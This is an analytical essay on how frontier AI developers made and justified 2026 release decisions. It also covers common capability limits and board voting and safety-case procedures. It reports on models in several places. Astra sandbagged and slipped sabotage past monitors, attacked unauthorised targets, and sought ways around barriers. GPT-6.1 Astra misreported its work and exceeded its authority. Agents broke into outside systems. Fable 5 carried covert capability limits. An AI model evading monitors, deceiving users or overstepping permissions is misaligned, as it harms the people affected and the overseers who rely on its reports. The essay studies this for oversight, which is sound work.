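Developers could avoid much of this trouble if they all accepted the same limit. In the example with two models, both developers would hold, and society would avoid a loss of 30. OpenAI made a general case for this in September 2026, arguing that international standards could set common baselines for safeguards and solve the problem that no developer wants to be careful alone (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*).

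On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the more specific proposal that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower values meaning better predictions. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the logarithm of GPT-4's perplexity on OpenAI's main test was about 0.91. A recent model that began to solve open mathematical problems reached about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4's uncertainty was about equal to a choice among 2.5 equally likely pieces of text, and the newer model's to a choice among 2.1.

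A single number is harder to reinterpret than a phrase such as "meaningfully increase", but Pachocki acknowledges serious weaknesses in this one. Developers use different test data, and OpenAI's comes from its own private code. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to what a model can do. Letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would take effect. He gave only an example of the progress that would allow developers to cross it, a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

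On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that these limits could change as confidence in safety improves, and that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Whoever judged whether confidence had improved would face the same temptation as a board that rewrites its own rule.

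Amodei's plan to "pace the frontier" includes common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA. Unlike Pachocki's limit, a limit on the rate of progress would slow the series of 10% steps without ending it. This could give safety research time to catch up, but would not guarantee that it did. Developers would also need to agree on how to measure progress and which checks would exempt a company from the limit.

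A common limit also works only if developers trust each other enough to hold or face a penalty for releasing. In the example, a developer that cares about all the harm should hold if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that its rival will hold too, so even imperfect inspection could be enough. A developer that receives the whole benefit of its own model but bears only a tenth of the added harm would gain by releasing either first (85) or second (47), so only a penalty larger than its gain would stop it. Altman has linked the perplexity proposal to the White House accord, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, but no court can enforce the accord, and The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the proposal.

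## Were the main release decisions of 2026 consistent with one another?

Outsiders can partly reconstruct four release decisions from 2026, two by Anthropic and two by OpenAI. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April but released its successor to the public in June. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days later. The main evidence for each of the first three decisions is a system card, the developer's long technical report on the model. OpenAI does not appear to have published one for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the evidence for that decision is mostly what its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters.

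The table covers the same six questions for each decision. The row on options is partly guesswork, because developers rarely publish the options they rejected. Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

| | Mythos Preview (April 7) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 9) | GPT-6 Astra (September 3) | GPT-6.1 Astra (September 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was known? | It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own | Cyber ability was modestly above Mythos Preview's, and alignment slightly worse | Cyber ability was Critical; alignment scores had improved, but the model was harder to monitor | It was more capable than Astra, but deceived users more and exceeded its authority |
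| Which threshold applied? | None that required the restriction | One for help with known chemical and biological weapons; none for cyber | Critical, for cyber | An unpublished bar for alignment |
| Which options were open? | Internal use only, selected partners, or everyone | Selected partners only, or everyone, with or without new safeguards | More delay, release with cyber limits, or full release | October release, limited access, or no release |
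| Who got access? | Organisations that maintain important software | Everyone (Fable 5); vetted partners (Mythos 5) | Selected organisations, then paying users and developers; a few testers for advanced cyber work | No customers |
| What reason did the company give? | The model could also help attackers | New safeguards made general use safe enough | Safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough | It "didn't quite meet the bar" |
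| What happened next? | Anthropic released a successor in June | A US order led to a 19-day suspension | OpenAI held back the next version | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later |

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw early in training that Mythos Preview was likely to be very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's alignment before wide use within the company began on February 24. Anthropic had never held such a review, and wanted to be sure the model would not damage the company's systems. After tests showed how well the model could attack software, Anthropic shared it with selected partners on terms that allowed only cybersecurity work.

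Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Under the policy, the company assessed four dangers: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, harm from a misaligned model, and a dramatic acceleration of research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and thought this would be true for new weapons even if everyone had access to the model. It assessed cyber ability, the main reason for the restriction, in a separate chapter, and confirmed in a footnote that the restriction did not stem from the policy.

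That footnote led to a dispute on the forum LessWrong. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* objected to the interpretation that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release, arguing that Anthropic had identified a specific threat and responded with a limited release. This argument supports the decision more than the policy, because Anthropic chose to be cautious and nothing in its policy required it to treat the next model with the same ability in the same way.

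However, Anthropic did announce a plan that outsiders can compare with the June release. According to its June launch post, it said in April that it hoped to give all users abilities of this level once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

Poor alignment does not explain the restriction on Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered it its best-aligned model by essentially every available measure, but warned that rare lapses could be very concerning in such a capable model. Late in its evaluation, Anthropic also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

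### What changed between April and June

Anthropic could not justify wider access on the grounds that its new model was weaker or better behaved than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one model. Without the extra safeguards, that model scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber tests and slightly lower on alignment. Anthropic was also less sure than before that the model fell short of the threshold for new biological weapons, and thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

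The safeguards changed much more. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch. Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, so ordinary users did not gain the abilities that Anthropic had restricted in April.

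The two configurations allow an unusually clean comparison because they have the same weights and came out on the same day. Anthropic kept the strongest cyber abilities restricted both times, which suggests that it had not simply become more tolerant of cyber risk. If it had, it could have given Mythos 5 to more people.

Anthropic also had new evidence about the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tried to break them, as did outside bug hunters and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but not impossible. This fits the plan it announced in April, but the word "reliably" in that plan sets no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards had met a fixed standard or Anthropic had settled for the best ones it could build by June.

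Filters against misuse also help less when a model oversteps on its own. Anthropic acknowledged that general access created new ways for a misaligned model to do harm, and Mythos 5 was slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. Yet the company rated this risk "very low" both times. A label that broad can hide a real increase. The June summary listed the risk as "low" until Anthropic corrected it 16 days later to match the full assessment. The error was probably harmless, but a reader who relied on the summary would have thought the risk had risen a level since April.

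Competition may have affected the timing. Anthropic gave no competitive reason for the June release, but its chief executive later said that holding back Mythos had probably used up much of a several-month lead. The shrinking lead gave the company a motive to finish the safeguards quickly, which would be consistent with its April plan, but also a motive to declare them finished too early. Readers cannot tell from the system card which motive prevailed, because it does not record whether Anthropic set the launch date before or after judging the safeguards ready.

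Anthropic launched Fable 5 with covert limits on helping people develop frontier AI models, because it worried about speeding up developers with weaker protections. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that it abandoned the covert limits a day after launch. The replacement safeguard passes such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic kept the aim and changed the method, so the reversal doesn't show that it had changed its mind about the risk.

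### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic suspended both models on June 12 because of a government order, not because it had reconsidered the release. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the order came from the US Department of Commerce and barred foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

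The government's reason is less certain. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

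Anthropic argued that this added almost nothing to what attackers already had. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the marginal risk was close to zero. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and wanted the order lifted. Officials may also have worried more about what else the same technique might make possible than about these particular flaws. A short restriction while they found out would have been defensible, although a narrower one might have disrupted users less.

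Anthropic then trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. By its own account, the company had made the product worse to stop something that posed little danger. This may have been justified to restore access, but the new safeguard could reflect the government's view of the risk more than the company's. Anthropic reports that the government's AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

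By September, Anthropic had relaxed one limit. According to the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, the model may do some searching for vulnerabilities that Fable 5 would have blocked, although the underlying model was at least as capable as Mythos 5 in the company's cyber tests (Anthropic). Relaxing a limit when the model is at least as capable is consistent only if something else has changed, such as better evidence that the permitted work mostly helps defenders.

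### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI's release of Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity was consistent with its own framework, which allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

A model can reach the level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws unaided or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on one test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra also did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led trials, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

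OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in which attackers tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers, monitoring and restricted access provided further protection. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, but "sufficiently", like Anthropic's "reliably", is too vague to determine whether a refusal rate of 85% would also have been enough.

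OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI wrote that its alignment results made it confident enough to release the model anyway, in effect letting an improvement in alignment make up for a loss in monitoring.

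Developers rely partly on a model's reasoning to check its alignment, so good alignment scores are weaker evidence if that reasoning becomes less revealing. OpenAI acknowledged that similar declines in how much future models' reasoning reveals would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

### Was Astra OpenAI's most aligned model?

OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date" two days before the launch. In one OpenAI test, models faced extremely hard hacking tasks alongside two decoy systems they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in about 55% of runs, and Astra did so in none. In another test, when models met a barrier such as being denied access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

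The UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects without authorisation in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out such simulated attacks. The attacks harmed nobody because other AI models supplied the responses of the outside systems.

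The two sets of tests therefore rank Astra and Sol in opposite orders. Both rankings could be correct. OpenAI's decoys were part of the test system, while the institute's targets appeared to be on the open internet, and Astra may be better than Sol at avoiding such decoys but worse at avoiding targets that seem to be on the internet. The drop from 60 runs to 2 suggests that Astra usually obeys a clear prohibition but sometimes exploits a gap in its instructions. Astra may also have gone further than Sol partly because it was better at hacking.

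A third possibility is that Astra misbehaved because it detected that the situation was artificial. Its reasoning often raised this possibility and sometimes identified inaccuracies in the simulation. The institute could not tell how much this influenced Astra's actions. The same doubt applies to Astra's good results. Apollo Research, which tested a nearly final version for three days, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

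OpenAI's claim is a fair summary of its own tests but too broad as a description of the model. Six days after the launch, the company expanded the system card's limitations section, stressing that a test without failures does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. Executives needed to weigh that limitation before the launch, and they may well have done so, but the later edit cannot show whether they did.

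### A fixed bar or a trade-off?

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, but worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe. Jain gave these details in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. A different model had got past network restrictions in training on September 20, so that incident was not direct evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra.

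OpenAI had cared about the same behaviour when it released GPT-6 Astra. Axios reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters at the launch that the company had taken particular care to teach the model to stay within what users intended. Astra did not always do so. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and Sol, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. In one case, Astra used a credential without permission.

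GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.1, therefore had the same kind of fault but differed in how often or how badly they overstepped. Without GPT-6.1's scores, outsiders can't judge whether the difference was large enough to justify opposite release decisions.

Even with the scores, at least three rules could explain both decisions. OpenAI might have a fixed bar for alignment that no gain in capability can offset. It might refuse to release any model less aligned than the one it replaces. Or it might weigh alignment against capability and have found that GPT-6.1's improvements were too small. The invented scores below show how these rules could give the same results for both models but different results for later ones. Under the weighing rule, one point of alignment is worth three points of capability, and each later model must be better overall than GPT-6 Astra.

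| Model | Alignment | Capability | Fixed bar of 88 | No worse than its predecessor | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 80 | Release | Release | Release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 84 | 90 | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| A slightly less aligned successor | 89 | 82 | Release | Hold | Hold |
| A far more capable successor | 86 | 120 | Hold | Hold | Release |

Jain's statements give mixed evidence on whether OpenAI weighed GPT-6.1's lapses against its benefits. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying "there's a trade off" between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, and OpenAI may have weighed that improvement against the lapses when it made its decision.

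But Jain may have been describing how OpenAI trains models. The company could balance persistence against overstepping in training and still hold the finished model to a fixed standard. Jain also said OpenAI had an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*), which fits a fixed standard better. That remark was about release to users, so it doesn't settle whether staff could keep using the model.

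If OpenAI was applying a fixed standard, it may have adopted that standard only recently. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's alignment tests, had become generally available less than two months earlier, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. If GPT-6.1 behaved better than Sol, OpenAI must have raised its standard since then. It had good reason to do so after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and it said it had tightened its alignment thresholds in response. Openly adopting a stricter standard after new evidence would not be inconsistent.

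Weighing benefits against risks could also have led OpenAI to accept less risk from GPT-6.1 than from GPT-6 Astra, even with the same values, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had a benefit of 100 and a potential loss of 3,000, as in the earlier example, giving a break-even probability of about 3.3%. If GPT-6.1 added a benefit of only 10, OpenAI should have released it only if it raised the probability of severe harm by less than about 0.33 percentage points.

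The documents do not show which rule OpenAI used. It cannot have had a policy of rejecting any decline in a safety measure, because it accepted one in monitoring when it released GPT-6 Astra. It could still have had a fixed minimum standard for alignment, which it considers its main protection against misbehaviour. The best evidence of that would be a written standard dated before the tests. OpenAI's estimates of loss-of-control risk would also show how much it thought the two models differed in that risk.

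News reports described OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 differently. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called it a delay, while Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, wrote that OpenAI had shelved the release. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, but customers received GPT-6.2 instead, so for them the result was much like a delay of several weeks. Directors might still have found a delay easier or harder to approve than cancelling a finished model.

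### Comparing the companies

Anthropic accepted a small decline in alignment in June, whereas OpenAI refused one in September. Both companies could still have been following the same rule, that a new model should behave no worse than the one people already use. The decisions look inconsistent if Fable 5 is compared with Mythos Preview, but the public never had Mythos Preview. Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly as well aligned as Opus 4.8, which the public did have. The sizes of the two declines might also explain the different decisions, but the companies use different tests, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.1 are missing.

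Anthropic and OpenAI ended up with similar arrangements for cyber ability. With both Fable 5 and Astra, the public received a powerful general model with strict cyber limits, while a small group received greater cyber access. OpenAI did this under a written cyber threshold and Anthropic without one. The threshold makes OpenAI's next decision somewhat easier to predict, because another model with these abilities should trigger the same requirements.

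Meta and Google also held back models that September, but there is less to compare. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and restricted access at first (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026). Neither fact shows what the company's tests had found or what would have changed its decision. A company might restrict access at first as a precaution, because it is short of computing power, or as an ordinary way to launch a product.

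### What outsiders cannot see

Companies do not normally publish the minutes of release meetings, so it is unclear who objected, which options the executives rejected and how late they received the test results. A system card explains a decision the company has already made, so the company has an incentive to present the evidence as supporting it. Companies can also revise a system card after publishing it, as both companies did, although published lists of changes make the revisions easier to follow.

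Outside reviews of these documents have limits too. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a research institute, compared Anthropic's June system card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were and did not test the models. Such a review can expose a missing test or a vague claim, but it can't show whether the company would have made the same decision in a different month.

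The lack of evidence is most serious for unreleased models. Independent researchers can test a public model and may contradict its developer, as the UK institute did after testing Astra. For GPT-6.1, they have only OpenAI's word that it fell short. OpenAI had little obvious reason to invent faults, but it could have exaggerated real ones to look careful, or played them down.

These four cases are also a poor sample. They attracted attention because the models were unusually powerful or because a company announced that it was holding one back. Most gate decisions concern minor updates and internal tools, and a company is more likely to publicise a careful decision than a careless one. Suppose a developer makes 20 release decisions in a year and applies a looser standard in three of them. Someone who examined four of the 20 at random would miss all three about half the time, and probably more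 often if the four were those the developer chose to publicise.

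## Which procedures help a board decide consistently?

Three directors, Ana, Ben and Carla, have agreed to release a model only if the evidence about it is complete and its safeguards are sufficient. Ana thinks the model meets both conditions. Ben doubts the safeguards, and Carla doubts the evidence.

| | Is the evidence complete? | Are the safeguards sufficient? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
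| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each of the two conditions, most directors agree that it is met, but most also vote against the release. No director has made a logical mistake. But the minutes would show that the board found both conditions met and held the model anyway, and nobody could tell from the minutes how the board would treat a similar model.

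### Voting on reasons or on the outcome

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where most judges on a panel may find that a contract was valid and most may find that the defendant broke it, yet most would still rule for the defendant. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting procedure can avoid the problem if it accepts any self-consistent set of views from each member, gives every member equal influence, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. Some combinations of views will leave the group with answers that are incomplete or contradict one another.

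In practice, a board has to vote on either the two conditions or the release, not both. If it votes on the conditions and lets the results decide the release, it releases the model against the wishes of Ben and Carla. If it votes only on the release, it holds the model.

Voting on the conditions gives the board reasons it can apply to the next model, but it also rewards tactical voting. Ben could get the hold he wants by pretending to share Carla's doubt about the evidence, and the minutes would then record a majority for a doubt that only Carla has. Voting on the release removes that incentive but doesn't give the board an agreed reason for its decision.

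The two methods also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each director judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others:

| Rule | Chance of release when both conditions hold | Chance of release when the safeguards are insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each condition | 80% | 9% |
| Majority vote on the release | 70% | 7% |
| Any director can veto the release | 26% | 0.4% |

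If the two situations are equally likely, voting on the conditions is best when the harm from a bad release is less than about four times the benefit of a good one. A majority vote on the release is best when the harm is between about four and seven times the benefit, and a veto is best above that. Both thresholds are higher if sound models are much more common than unsound ones. Extra votes and vetoes help much less if all three directors rely on the same flawed test report.

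Giving each director a veto removes the dilemma, because the board then releases the model only when all three directors accept both conditions, whether they vote on the conditions or on the release. But in the example, the board would hold back nearly three out of four sound models.

### Scoring the options

A board could score its options instead of asking yes-or-no questions. In the table below, "learning" means what the developer would find out about the model.

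| | Benefit | Safety | Learning | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 35% | 50% | 15% | |
| Full release | 100 | 0 | 60 | 44 |
| Limited access | 40 | 80 | 100 | 69 |
| Hold | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Full release, for example, gets 0.35 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.15 × 60 = 44. The board can also check how much the result depends on the weights. If it keeps benefit and learning in the ratio of 7 to 3, limited access ranks first for any safety weight from about 27% to 74%, so a director who wants 40% and one who wants 65% don't have to settle their disagreement.

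However, a safety weight of 50% has no clear meaning until the board defines safety scores of 0 and 100. Suppose that in this example a full release carries a 5% chance of a severe attack, limited access carries a 1% chance, and a hold carries none. For the next model, the risks are a fifth as large, so a full release carries a 1% chance. If staff again score the riskiest option 0 and the safest 100, and the board keeps the 50% weight, one percentage point of risk counts as much as five did before. To value a point of risk as before, the board has to cut the safety weight from 50 to 10 while leaving the others at 35 and 15. Safety then makes up about 17% of the total weight, and full release scores 73 against 62 for limited access. A board that kept the old percentages would choose limited access again and seem consistent, although it had given each point of risk five times as much weight.

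In experiments, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber (1993) found that people changed their weights far too little when the range of a criterion changed. A board can help correct for this by asking directors how much benefit they would give up to move from the riskiest option under consideration to the safest, instead of asking how important safety is.

Neglecting the range can also let an option that nobody wants change which option wins. Suppose an executive proposes letting anyone download the original model, which would bring the same benefit and learning as a full release but a 25% chance of a severe attack. If staff stretch the safety scale so that the new option gets 0, full release rises from 0 to 80 on safety and limited access from 80 to 96. With the old weights, full release now beats limited access by 84 to 77. The download option comes last with 44, but adding it has reversed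 the order of the other two, although nothing about them has changed. If the board had increased the safety weight to match the wider scale, limited access would still have come first.

A rank reversal occurs when adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear found one in the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that derives scores by comparing options in pairs. Adding a copy of an existing option could change which option ranked first. A board can avoid the problem by fixing the ends of each scoring scale before anyone lists the options. It should then change its ranking of the old options only if the new one gives the board new information about the model.

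### A limit before the scores

In a weighted total, a large enough benefit can outweigh any risk. If a model brought three times the benefit on the same scale, full release would score 114 and limited access 97, even though full release carries a 5% chance of a severe attack. Directors who would never accept that chance need a limit that rules out such options before anyone adds up scores.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers first set such a limit as a probability of harm over a period of time, then translate it into pairs of measurable thresholds. If a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a matching score, or development stops until they do. For example, if the limit is a 0.1% yearly chance of a severe attack and a model without safeguards would raise that chance to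 2%, the safeguards must prevent 95% of attacks. If the model would raise it to 4%, they must prevent 97.5%.

Once the board has fixed the limit and knows the model's ability, it cannot choose a convenient standard for the safeguards. But it can still be too optimistic about the link between test scores and attacks, which depends on expert estimates. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before training ends, so that it doesn't delay the release. Ziosi and colleagues likewise place the choice of risk criteria at the planning stage of standard risk management, before anyone analyses a particular risk.

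Ideally, the board would not choose the limit alone. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set it, with a margin of safety. They point out that food and drug makers are not the sole judges of their own products either. Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should set the limit, but suggest that developers publish their own in the meantime.

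If every option exceeds the limit, including a hold, the board can only choose the least dangerous one and work on reducing the risk.

### Judging each part before the whole

Scores and limits depend on the judgements behind them, and a director who already favours a release may rate everything about the model generously. The Mediating Assessments Protocol is meant to prevent this. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony published it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), and the book *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes it in more detail.

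Before seeing any results, the board lists a few questions that together should settle the decision. For a release, it might ask how much the model helps attackers, how well the safeguards stop them, how the model behaves without supervision and how much users would gain. Different staff then answer each question without seeing the other answers, so that an alarming result on hacking doesn't lower the estimate of the benefit. Where possible, they answer with a comparison, such as "better safeguards than eight of our last ten releases", because two people can mean different things by "strong".

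At the meeting, the directors take one question at a time. They each write down a rating, look at how far the ratings differ, discuss the reasons and then rate again. Nobody argues for or against the release during this stage. The directors decide only after every question has a rating and the chair has shown them the whole set. Kahneman and his colleagues want boards to use their intuition at this point, so the directors don't have to follow the average.

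The idea goes back to the 1950s, when Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interviews with recruits. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which predicted performance very poorly. He had them score six traits one after another. The sum of the scores predicted performance much better, and so did an overall impression that interviewers gave after the scoring. In research on hiring, Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimated that ratings from structured interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

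Evidence also supports writing down judgements before discussing them. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see the others' estimates. Seeing these moved the students' estimates closer together without making the group more accurate, and it made the students more confident. Li Lu and colleagues (2012) pooled 65 studies of groups whose members knew different facts. Groups were about eight times less likely to find the best option when the decisive facts were spread among the members than when everybody had them all, partly because people mostly discussed what they all knew. If directors write down their ratings before the discussion, one with an unusual rating at least has a reason to explain it.

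Joshua Becker and colleagues (2017) found that people's estimates improved when they exchanged them as equals. In groups with one central member, the result depended on how good that member's estimate was. A chief executive is likely to be that central member on a board, and should probably speak last.

All of this evidence comes from recruits, job applicants, students and other participants in experiments. The complete protocol does not appear to have been tested in a controlled trial with any board. It also doesn't remove the discursive dilemma, because each part could satisfy a majority of directors even if a majority opposes the release. The chair could at least see this from the separate ratings.

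### Safety cases

The protocol leaves the conclusion open until the end, whereas a safety case starts from the claim that a system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie that claim to a given context, which can change between the stages of a release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that deployment can mean anything from API access to published weights, so an argument that is good enough for one stage may fail at the next.

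The writer of a safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. Apollo Research's assessment of whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer is a good illustration. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it covers four narrower claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
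- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Writing out the claims shows how they depend on one another. For example, if monitors could not detect the reasoning, a clean record in internal use would be weak evidence, because nobody would have noticed an attempt.

Safety cases can also show when a developer's reasons have changed. *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments for an AI system's safety: that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted even though it could cause one, and that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. A board that released one model because it was too weak to cause a catastrophe can't use the same argument for a much stronger successor. If the arguments for both releases are written down, the directors will see that their reason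 has changed.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply the idea to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes how the company wants the review to work. The team responsible for a training run writes the safety case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case in performance reviews. The board's safety committee can read it, and auditors get enough access to check it. Staff must have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem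 that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw.

These guidelines do not yet govern release decisions. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November 18, OpenAI said the processes it had introduced included safety cases. Extending the dissent and the veto to releases would be a natural next step.

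thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the reliance on listing risks, since a list may leave out the one that matters. He also wants more people to have a veto, including the board and technical staff. More vetoes would catch more dangerous models, but they would also stop more sound ones. With five veto holders as fallible as Ana, Ben and Carla, only 11% of sound models would get through. In practice, people would probably use a veto only when they had serious doubts, so fewer sound models would fail.

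### Arguing for a decision already made

Critics of safety cases object that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The engineer Nancy Leveson made this point in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that safety analysts try to show that a system is unsafe. The danger is greatest when staff write the safety case to fit a launch date that is already set.

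In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. In an official review in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the work as paperwork. Having a thick document may even have made them less alert. The accident shows that a regulated industry with far more experience than AI developers can produce a bad safety case, though one accident can't show that safety cases do more harm than good.

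OpenAI's dissent report directly addresses the objection, but its value may depend on whether the writer really disagrees. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), groups produced more and better ideas when a member sincerely disagreed than when a member only played devil's advocate. A company should therefore ask someone who already has doubts to write the dissent, rather than choosing a writer by availability.

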